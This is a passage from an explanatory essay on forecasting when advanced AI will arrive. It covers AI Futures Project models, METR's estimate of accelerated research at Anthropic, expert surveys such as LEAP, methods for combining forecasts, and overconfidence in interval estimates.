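The slowdown moves the median by two years and the 90th percentile by ten. With the slowdown, the forecaster should also think the milestone is further away than it seemed before if it has not arrived by the end of 2030, because the chance of arrival in the following year is then less than 6%, down from 14% a year earlier.

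The forecasts by Lifland and colleagues that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026 have this shape to varying degrees. Eli Lifland's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the arrival of the Automated Coder (AC) were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070, and Brendan Halstead's were January 2027, January 2029 and January 2050. Daniel Kokotajlo's 90th percentile was April 2030, so he thought AC would probably arrive before a slowdown in the inputs could matter much.

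### From coding uplift to a date

The group's earlier model used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute AC would need. This worked badly because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to AC. In August the group added two other methods and gave the most weight to one based on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a kind of work. An uplift of 2x in programming means programmers work twice as fast as they would without AI.

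With no useful AI, uplift is 1x, so the part that AI contributes is uplift minus one. Lifland and colleagues' simple version assumes that this part doubles at regular intervals until it reaches the level of an AC:

months to AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x now and 20x at AC, with a doubling time of five months. The AI contribution (the uplift minus 1) therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 = 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The table shows how long it takes from other starting values, keeping the uplift at AC at 20x.

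| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Months to AC | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3.5 months | 2.7 | 9 | May 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |

People who accept the formula can still disagree by two years, and there is some evidence for each of these starting values. Anthropic's staff estimated their own coding uplift at 4x in April 2026, up from 1.25x seven months earlier. That implies a doubling time of two months, or about 3.5 months after correcting for one unusually strong model. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

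Other evidence is mixed. Anthropic reported that its staff were producing eight times as much code. In a July note, METR (2026) calculated that if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, total output should have risen by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. People also seem to confuse speed with value. In a survey of AI tool users that METR (2026) reported in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast but estimated that the value of the work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

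The threshold for AC matters less, since raising it from 20x to 32x, the median in the group's full model, delays AC by less than four months. Forecasters who use time horizons disagree about their threshold by a factor of thousands.

The third method uses revenue. The leading company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the group extended that relationship and guessed how much a company with an AC would be earning. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is somewhat stronger evidence because he chose his inputs before working out what they implied. But he made all the guesses himself, and all three methods use the same projections of effective compute, so an error in those projections would move all three dates together.

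### What decides whether the feedback loop grows

The usual inputs to AI progress come from outside AI. Research labour is becoming an exception, because better AI does more of the research that leads to better AI. If this feedback loop is strong enough, progress could speed up even while the supply of chips grows slowly, and arrival dates after 2030 would be much less likely.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop between AI and AI research into three stages. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Extra labour may not raise total effort much, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. The same effort may also achieve less over time, because researchers find the easy improvements first.

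The loop speeds up progress only if each improvement in AI raises research effort by more than it raises the work needed for the next improvement. Suppose each doubling of AI's software quality raises research effort by 80%, while the next doubling requires 50% more work. The next doubling then takes 1.5/1.8 = 83% as long. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes 10 and the third 8.3, and progress keeps accelerating until something else limits it.

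If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and the supply of computing power is fixed, an 80% increase in labour raises total effort by only 34% (√1.8 ≈ 1.34). The next doubling then takes 1.5/1.34 = 1.12 times as long, so the intervals grow from 12 months to 13.4 and then 15. Progress slows even though the AI is as helpful as before. Forecasters who disagree about this assumption can therefore expect the same AI systems to lead to either accelerating or slowing progress.

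A feedback loop in which AI speeds up research still matters to a forecast if it fades. AI that took over most research would make progress much faster for a time, even if each later improvement came more slowly.

### November 2026

METR had unusual access to the loop in autumn 2026, when its staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They found that Anthropic's pace on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled, and they guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

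Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. The main public figure is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that other assumptions about task difficulty give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of them fit about equally well. Including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

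*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) compares METR's estimates with forecasts the AI Futures Project had published less than three months earlier. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR estimates, then AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive of the group's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

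In August Kokotajlo gave even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would exist before 2029. By 10 November all the group's forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. They supported the change with several calculations.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
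| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing uplift from each added point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of their uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Run the full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because most of the methods draw on data from one company, much of it from the same year. Several would also give later dates if METR's estimate were too high. The last method gave a later date once the group also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May, because growth from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months is slower than in most of the simulations the group had kept.

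### How much faster are the researchers?

Critics have mostly attacked the idea that AI caused the acceleration. If it did, it must be helping researchers far more than the 1.7x suggests. Cotra assumes that better algorithms normally provide between half and two-thirds of AI progress and that training compute provides the rest. For total progress to double while training compute stays on trend, algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If researchers and experiments contribute equally, labour has to increase by the square of that factor. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration, she gets a range of four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, so she guesses that today's labour uplift is about 10x.

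Other models give lower figures. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double overall progress, or around eight times as fast in the AI Futures Project's model.

Cotra noticed that Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 12x, which fits her guess. But they did so by reacting with emoji in informal polls, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds even 7x hard to believe. He had earlier endorsed METR's findings and used that figure to explain them. He then asked what it would mean in a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

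labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45.

In this formula, making labour seven times as productive has the same effect as multiplying experiment compute by 7^(0.55/0.45), or 10.8. Anthropic should therefore prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute to losing its best AI models. By a similar calculation, it should also prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing those models. Tadepalli doubts that many people at Anthropic would agree.

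OpenAI asked its own researchers this kind of question. Tadepalli reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. He calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3x and overall progress only 10 to 12% faster. The comparison leaves out the help GPT-5.2 already gave, but that model came out shortly after METR's baseline period ended, so it is a fair starting point for explaining what has changed since. The larger weakness is that the survey covers a different company.

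METR ruled out training compute as another cause of the acceleration, but not experiment compute. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even without any help from AI. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, calculates that allowing for extra experiment compute would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

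An acceleration that depends on extra chips will fade sooner than one that comes from AI labour alone. A company can move chips from customers to researchers only until the customers complain, and the total supply of chips grows 2.3-fold a year. Forecasts therefore need to distinguish between the two kinds of acceleration, even if AI was the reason for buying the extra chips.

Tadepalli also objects to the step from SAR to TED-AI. METR studied AI research, where companies have plenty of data and can check many results automatically. Its findings shouldn't change the mind of anyone who expected AI to struggle in medicine or management for lack of suitable data. This objection seems right, and it applies more strongly to the 35 to 65% forecast for TED-AI than to the forecast for SAR. His remaining argument is weaker. He points out that Google's public models have caught up with Anthropic's,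 which would be surprising if the company with the best internal AI were extending its lead. But he admits that Google is probably still behind on internal models, and Google has other advantages.

Davidson takes a middle position. He shifted strongly towards expecting earlier automation of AI research, and less strongly towards expecting a loop that keeps accelerating. Anthropic's progress is evidence against the extreme view that extra labour is useless without faster growth in computing power. But it provides little evidence about whether a shortage of chips would stop the acceleration once progress reaches several times today's pace. Davidson thinks the loop could still keep accelerating or fail to.

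### Wrong numbers or the wrong model?

A modeller can be uncertain about a model's *parameters*, the numbers that go into it, or about whether its equations have the right form. Most simulations account only for uncertainty about the parameters. They draw thousands of values for parameters such as the doubling time and the threshold, and report the spread of the results. Every run uses the same equations, so the spread doesn't reflect the possibility that the equations are wrong.

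Changes to uncertain parameters can move a forecast by years. In April 2026, AI Futures Project attributed its earlier dates partly to two revised guesses. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon that AC would need from three years to one. With a constant four-month doubling time, the second change alone brings AC forward by more than six months.

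In June 2025, a pseudonymous blogger, titotal, published a long critique of *AI 2027* that was mainly about the form of its model. The original forecast gave a 45% chance that time horizons would grow faster than exponentially even without AI speeding up research. According to titotal, the data gave almost no support for such a curve, its exact shape was arbitrary, and many other curves fitted the same points.

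The choice of curve largely determines the forecast date. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings fit into 5/0.1 = 50 months. Twelve doublings take 36 months and 22 take 45. An AI whose time horizon is a thousand times shorter needs about ten more doublings, so it reaches the same threshold only nine months later. Measurements of today's AI therefore hardly affect the date.

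Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, accepted that a graph they had publicised did not show a typical run of the model, dropped one of their arguments for the accelerating curve, and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. But he defended the curve itself. He thought going from a horizon of 100 years to one of 1,000 was much easier than going from one day to ten, since someone who can manage a century-long project has few new skills left to learn. Without the curve, he still got a more than 10% chance that superhuman coders would exist by the end of 2027. He also thought it better to estimate an important factor by intuition than to leave it out, and called theirs the least bad model available. He later added that fixing the problems might move the group's median significantly after all.

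titotal was right about how little the data could settle. The later reanalysis of METR's data, in which four different curves fitted about equally well, supports that part of the critique. Yet events have since stayed fairly close to the pace of *AI 2027*, which someone who dismissed the forecast along with the model would not have expected. A weak argument for an early date is not evidence for a late one.

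Forecasters can allow for mistakes in the model by adjusting its output, but they have to guess the direction. In 2025 the group's model gave late 2028 for superhuman coders. Lifland suspected it had errors he hadn't found, so he chose 2030 instead, and in August 2026 he still thought the later date looked better. He also adjusted the new model's forecast to be later, but by less. Halstead likewise lowered the new model's probability of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. But if METR is right, the new model turned out three months later to have been too slow. An allowance for unknown errors should therefore widen the forecast in both directions.

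The surprise could mean that the model is sound but its parameters are unusual, that the model's form is wrong, or that METR overestimated the effect of AI. By keeping only the simulations that matched a 1.7x speed-up, the group in effect assumed the first explanation. If the model's form is wrong, those simulations may have reached 1.7x for the wrong reasons, and there is little reason to trust the February 2027 date. If Tadepalli is right about experiment compute, much of the surprise disappears and the forecast should be closer to the August ones.

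As a rough guide to the choice between the first two, suppose a forecaster was 80% sure of the model's form in August, and that other reasonable models would have given a 30% chance of what METR reported. Taking METR's estimate as correct, her confidence in the model should fall to

0.8 × 0.04 / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 35%.

She would then need to put most weight on models that nobody has built yet. Lifland and colleagues tried several changes to their own model's parameters and form, but could not firmly conclude which one explained the error.

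## Whom should we ask, and what does their disagreement mean?

In November 2026, Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. That spring, the median expert on a large panel had expected AGI, a less demanding milestone, around 2050. Both reports can be accurate, because "experts" covers people who know different things, have different reasons for speaking and have different events in mind.

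### What each group knows and wants

AI researchers understand the methods best, but most work on a small part of the field and few have practised forecasting. The best-known survey of them is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues. According to AI Impacts, 2,778 people who had published in six leading venues took part in October 2023, up from about 700 the year before. Respondents' pay did not depend on the accuracy of their forecasts.

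Superforecasters are used to giving probabilities and having them scored. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a tournament funded by an American intelligence agency. They usually know about AI second-hand, and they tend to start from how often similar things have happened, which probably made their forecasts of AI benchmark results less accurate.

Forecasting sites such as Metaculus let anyone make or change a forecast at any time, so their forecasts can respond to news faster than surveys can. But participants choose their own questions, and people who expect AI to change everything are presumably more eager to forecast it. Some questions attract very few people. *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*, a question on a play-money market, stood at 69% with only four traders.

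Company leaders see unreleased models and know what their companies plan to build. But predicting that AGI will arrive soon helps them attract investors and staff, and people who think it is far away seldom start companies to build it. Leaders also rarely give probabilities or exact definitions, which makes their forecasts hard to grade.

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to reduce some of these problems. Its first three surveys included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also questions 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. It sends five or six questions a month, plans to continue for at least three years, and repeats some questions to see whether individuals change their minds.

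The panel still has a selection problem. Only about 7% of the roughly 4,000 experts on the institute's lists took part. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of the target group. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents but 18% of the target group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that weighting the answers for these differences changed little. But weighting can't correct for anything the institute didn't measure, such as how important people already thought AI was when they agreed to years of surveys about it.

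Within the panel, a person's profession makes little difference to their forecasts, so replacing the economists with computer scientists would hardly move the median. The institute made 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups and found a significant difference in 32, when chance would produce about 20. The groups are small, so it could have missed moderate differences. Superforecasters' answers were indistinguishable from experts' in 69% of comparisons, and in the rest superforecasters usually expected less progress. Replacing the whole panel with company leaders, however, would move the median by about twenty years.

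### Current forecasts side by side

The panel's latest dates for AGI come from its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The next two waves covered other subjects, which the Institute describes in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

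| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
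| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | TED-AI exists, assuming no deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Elon Musk | December 2024 | AI exceeds the intelligence of all humans combined | About 100% by 2030 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI is better than almost all people at almost everything | By 2026 or 2027 |
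| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI, undefined | Probably by January 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | AI has all human cognitive abilities | Between 2030 and 2035, possibly nearer 2030 |

The panel's 2050 estimate applies only if AGI arrives this century. The median expert gave that an 80% chance and, if it happens, a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier. Together, these figures imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 25%) and even odds by around 2057. These results are rough because the median answers to different questions may come from different people.

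Different definitions explain part of the gap between the panel's forecast and the AI Futures Project's. TED-AI only has to exist inside one company, while the panel's AGI must be on sale, fairly cheap and convincing to most of the panel. Lifland and colleagues also assume no deliberate slowdown. These differences could easily account for several years of the gap, but could hardly account for twenty.

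The forecasts were also made at different times. The panel answered before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and before METR published its estimates for Anthropic, so its median may have changed since. Over the previous nine months, its views had changed only slowly. In both the first and eighth waves, the institute asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards and 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 15% of participants raised their rating by more than a point, while 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

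Superforecasters are no longer reliably more cautious than other groups. In spring 2026, they expected AI to reach an 80% success rate on eight-hour software tasks in 2028, two years earlier than experts did and nine years earlier than the public did.

### How wording changes the answer

Most of the 69-year gap between the 2023 survey's dates for all tasks and all occupations comes from wording. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that different participants received the two questions, so the gap does not mean that individuals contradicted themselves. Earlier surveys had similar gaps, with medians of 2061 and 2138 in 2016, and 2060 and 2164 in 2022. Between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier, about a fifth of the difference that wording made.

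Perhaps people who read "tasks" think of what AI can nearly do already, while people who read "occupations" picture a surgeon or a judge, but the survey did not establish the reason. Its organisers also asked half the participants for the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for probabilities 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

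Even the format in which people give a probability can change their answer. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. This is an extreme case, since people have little feel for very small probabilities, but some respondents also have to give very small probabilities when forecasting AI a few years ahead.

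### A share of votes reported as a probability

LEAP's own first wave shows how easily a question can go wrong. It described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans in most fields. The institute asked what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. In its results, published on 10 November 2025, the institute reported these predicted shares of panelists as the chances of rapid and slow progress.

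A predicted share of votes is not a probability, and two people with very different beliefs about AI can predict the same share. Someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 23%, and so should someone who thinks there is a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will.

The share can also be well above the probability. Suppose a panelist sees a 10% chance of rapid progress. She expects 70% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 15% to choose it anyway if it doesn't. Her average expectation is then

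0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 15% = 20.5%.

The institute scores these answers by squared error, so the best answer is the average. She should therefore say 20.5%, about twice her actual probability of rapid progress.

Readers of the report, including the blogger titotal, pointed out the mistake, and by early December the institute had corrected it. Its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. But the correction could not fix the answers already collected. If the people who wrote the question confused a share with a probability, some panelists probably did too, and nobody can tell which ones. The choice of scenarios may also have influenced panelists. Even the slow scenario included household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes, and anyone who expected less progress still had to treat it as the nearest match.

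The institute had a good reason to ask about votes. People will probably disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the institute can score the forecasts against a definite count of the panel's votes.

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check yet

A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether she was right, and she can adjust. Someone forecasting AI in 2036 gets no feedback for ten years, and a prize she might collect then is worth little to her now. She has little reason to spend an afternoon on the question, and may have more reason to give an answer that sounds sensible to colleagues or supports a policy she favours.

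LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys and adds prizes for accuracy. Its scoring rules are *proper*, which means that a forecaster expects the best score when she reports what she believes. One example of a proper rule is the Brier score, where lower is better. If she believes an event has a 30% chance and says so, she expects a score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If she says 10% to appear more certain, she expects 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25. But a large prize for only the top few can undermine this incentive, because extreme forecasts win more often even though they do worse on average.

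The panel's members were paid and gave the questions a moderate amount of attention. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, or about eight minutes a question, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey. Todd says his own forecasts for the panel were rushed.

For questions that will take decades to settle, or may never be settled, the institute has considered *reciprocal scoring*, a method that Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021. In a simple version, two groups of skilled forecasters answer the same question separately, and each forecaster's score depends on how close she comes to the other group's median, so she can receive it within days. If she expects the other group to be honest and as well informed as she is, her best guess at its median is also her best guess at the truth, so she has an incentive to think carefully.

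Reciprocal scoring can make forecasters more careful, but it can't correct a mistake they all share, and it fails when one of them knows or sees something the others don't. Suppose that in 2025 a panelist gave AI an 80% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027. The panel's median was 10%, so reciprocal scoring would have rewarded her for writing something near 10%, but AI solved such a problem a year later.

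The institute used no such method in LEAP's first three waves. It also hopes to identify the panelists who are accurate on short-range questions and see what they believe about the long run. This would give faster feedback, but in the 2022 tournament short-range accuracy was almost unrelated to long-run views on catastrophic risk.

### How much of the spread is disagreement?

A group's forecasts can be spread out because each person is unsure or because people disagree. The institute separated the two on every question for which panelists gave a range. It fitted a distribution to each person's answers and added the distributions together to make a mixture. The variance of a mixture has two parts:

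total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means.

Across these questions, 49% of the total variance came from uncertainty within individual experts and 51% from disagreement between them. For the public, 37% came from within individuals, so members of the public were more certain than experts relative to how much they disagreed.

For one question, experts forecast the share of American working hours that generative AI would assist in 2030. Their median forecast was 18%. The mixture of their probability distributions had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, and 53% of its variance came from individual experts' own uncertainty. If every expert had the same mean but remained as unsure as before, the standard deviation would still be 22 × √0.53 ≈ 16 points. Finding the expert with the right view of AI would therefore remove only about a quarter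 of the spread.

These shares are approximate because panelists gave only their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the institute had to guess the ends of each distribution. If the experts were overconfident, as people usually are, their ranges were too narrow.

The panelists' written reasons show that much of their disagreement does not come from missing information. In 2025, two experts had seen the same events but judged them differently. One thought nothing in the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release justified expecting rapid progress over the next five years. The other thought progress over much the same period had been immense and expected highly autonomous systems by 2030.

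Forecasters can also agree on a number while disagreeing about the reasons behind it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 panelists gave incompatible explanations for the high valuations of AI companies and the rush to build data centres. Some saw a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise revenue without extra staff. Two panelists with these opposing views might give the same figure for 2030 but very different ones for 2035.

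Conditional questions help show what experts disagree about. In June and July 2026, the institute asked what would happen if AI progress were rapid. The median expert expected economic growth in advanced economies to reach 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades, and gave a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. Someone who expects superhuman AI to multiply growth many times over therefore disagrees with this panel about the technology's economic effects as well as when it will arrive, and seeing it arrive would settle only part of that disagreement.

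Experts can also respond to one another. In the *Delphi* method, they see each other's anonymous answers and reasons, then revise their own over several rounds. Sarma and colleagues cite a review that found 13 Delphi studies of AI's future between 2014 and 2024. The answers usually move closer together, but this can happen because people learn something or because they give way to the majority.

### Two ways to combine forecasts

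Suppose two experts forecast when some milestone will be reached. Each forecast is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one year, one centred on 2029 and the other on 2045. A planner who trusts the experts equally can combine their forecasts in two ways.

She can average either their probabilities or their percentiles. To average probabilities, for each date she averages the chances the two experts give to the milestone having arrived by then. The result is a mixture with both peaks, each half as high as before. To average percentiles, she finds the date halfway between their 10th percentiles, does the same with their medians, and so on. The result is a single narrow peak at 2037.

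| | First expert | Second expert | Average of probabilities | Average of percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 2028 | 2044 | 2028 | 2036 |
| Median | 2029 | 2045 | 2037 | 2037 |
| 90th percentile | 2030 | 2046 | 2046 | 2038 |
| Chance by 2033 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | 50% | Almost 0% |
| Chance between 2035 and 2039 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 95% |

The two combinations have the same median but lead to opposite plans. If the planner averages the experts' percentiles, she becomes almost certain that the arrival will fall in a period both experts ruled out. If she averages their probabilities instead, she should prepare both for an arrival around 2029 and for a long wait. She should not plan around the median of this second forecast, because it falls in a gap where an arrival is very unlikely.

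Averaging probabilities suits experts who hold rival theories. One may expect AI to speed up its own development and reach a milestone near 2029, while another expects a chip shortage to prevent this speedup and delay the milestone until about 2045. Neither theory supports the midpoint, 2037. Averaging percentiles suits people who share a theory and differ because of small errors in their inputs. If two analysts extend the same exponential trend and get 2031 and 2033 because they measured the doubling time slightly differently, 2032 is a sensible compromise, and there is no reason to expect two peaks in the combined forecast.

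If every forecaster is well calibrated, averaging their probabilities into a mixture generally gives a distribution that is too wide, because it adds their disagreement to ranges that were already wide enough. But forecasters' ranges are often too narrow, so the extra width can be useful. A mixture is usually the better choice for forecasting AI in the 2030s, where the main dispute is about theories.

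Published medians are calculated in different ways. AI Impacts got 2047 by fitting a curve to each of 1,714 responses and averaging the curves into a mixture. LEAP's 2050 is the median of the experts' own medians, and its 2039 and 2065 are the median answers for a lower and a higher percentile. Like averaging percentiles, this leaves out much of the disagreement between experts. For the share of working hours that are AI-assisted, LEAP's method gives a middle range of 9 to 28%, while a mixture gives 7 to 35%. Anyone who reads 2039 to 2065 as the panel's full uncertainty will underestimate the chance of both early and late arrival.

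AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalysed the 2023 survey by combining the answers about tasks and occupations and reporting the median expert's probability instead of the average. This gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, whereas the original method had given a 50% chance that machines would be better at every task by 2047. The new estimate is lower partly because it includes the pessimistic answers about occupations, and partly because it uses a median instead of an average. A quarter of the experts put the chance of full automation by 2048 at 1% or less.

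Whichever method a planner uses, she also has to choose how to weight the forecasters. Equal weighting is less neutral than it seems because it counts shared evidence once for each forecaster who relies on it. If nine forecasters rely on the same graph of time horizons and a tenth has studied the supply of chips, the graph gets nine-tenths of the weight.

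## How can wide uncertainty be stated precisely?

A planner's combined range depends on the ranges her forecasters give, however she weights them, and people usually give ranges that are too narrow. Experimenters have often asked people for a range they are 90% sure contains the answer to a question, such as how long the Nile is. Moore and Healy report in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* that such ranges contain the answer less than half the time.

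### What makes ranges too narrow, and what widens them

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed the early experiments. Most experimenters had asked for the 1st and 99th percentiles, so only 2% of the true values should have fallen outside the range, but 20 to 50% did. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, who tested students at Harvard Business School, found that stronger wording hardly helped. Students missed 46% of the true values when they gave 1st and 99th percentiles and 47% when they gave "minimum possible" and "maximum possible" values.

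One explanation is that people start from their best guess and move too little in each direction. If so, the way an experimenter asks the question should matter. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, compared two ways of asking for an 80% interval. Some people gave both ends at once, while others answered separate questions, one for a value they were 90% sure was too low and one for a value they were 90% sure was too high. The two methods should produce the same interval, but in an essay defending human judgement, Mandelkern and a co-author report that the intervals contained the truth 39% of the time with the single question and 57% with the separate ones.

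Soll and Klayman found that part of the problem is inconsistency in the width of people's intervals. Suppose a person's errors follow a normal curve and her 80% intervals are the right width on average, but half are 50% too narrow and half are 50% too wide. Her intervals will contain the truth only 71% of the time, because she loses more from the narrow ones than she gains from the wide ones. The main problem was that the intervals were too narrow on average, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been. On a normal curve, a 90% interval that narrow contains the truth 49% of the time, which is about what experimenters usually find.

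Lichtenstein and colleagues describe several changes that reduced the number of misses. Each row of the table compares results within one experiment. The questions differed between experiments, so results in different rows are not comparable.

| Change | True values outside the 98% range, without the change | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed feedback after ten questions | 39% | 23% |
| Feedback over four sessions | 39% | 12% |
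| Asking for the 10th and 90th percentiles as well | 10% | 7% |
| Asking for the middle of the range before the extremes | 16% | 8% |
| Naming values and asking for their probabilities | 34% | 5% |

The last change is easy to apply to AI. An interviewer can ask for the chance that a milestone will arrive by 2028, by 2031 and by 2036, instead of asking for an interval of dates. Haran developed a similar method, in which the forecaster divides the whole range of possible values into bins and gives a probability for each. This method reduced overconfidence and sometimes removed it.

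People can also check their own ranges, though not every check helps. According to *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, Teigen and Jorgensen asked people for 90% ranges, then asked how often those ranges would contain the truth, and got much lower figures, such as 50%. A forecaster who notices such a gap should widen her range. But when Hession and McCarthy urged students to make sure the middle of their range held half the probability, most of those who adjusted it made it narrower.

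Expertise doesn't prevent overconfidence. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv found that information technology professionals were about as overconfident as students. The professionals' ranges were better centred but also narrower, and the two effects cancelled out. Park and Budescu (2015) showed in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* that combining ranges from several people improves calibration. Practice with quick feedback also helps. In two experiments, weather forecasters gave ranges for the next day's high temperature that should have missed 25% of the time. The ranges missed 21% of the time in one experiment and 27% in the other.

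Overconfidence also tends to grow as people look further ahead. The New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics reports, based on forecasts from 1982 to 2022, that professional economic forecasters judge their own uncertainty fairly well up to a year ahead, but not beyond (Axios, *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look*, 2024). Even their first-year forecasts may be more overconfident than this suggests. In another study of professional economic forecasts, forecasters were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time (The Irish Times, *Professional forecasters can't forecast*, 2024). The people who predicted AI progress for 2025 did much better, but one year of success gives little reason to trust the width of anyone's ten-year range.

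### Widening a range of dates

If a forecaster's 90% ranges are 40% as wide as they should be, she needs to make them two and a half times as wide. For dates, she should do this on a logarithmic scale. Suppose she is 90% sure a milestone is between two and eight years away. On a linear scale, widening that range around its five-year midpoint would make it run from 2.5 years ago to 12.5 years ahead, even though the milestone has not arrived yet.

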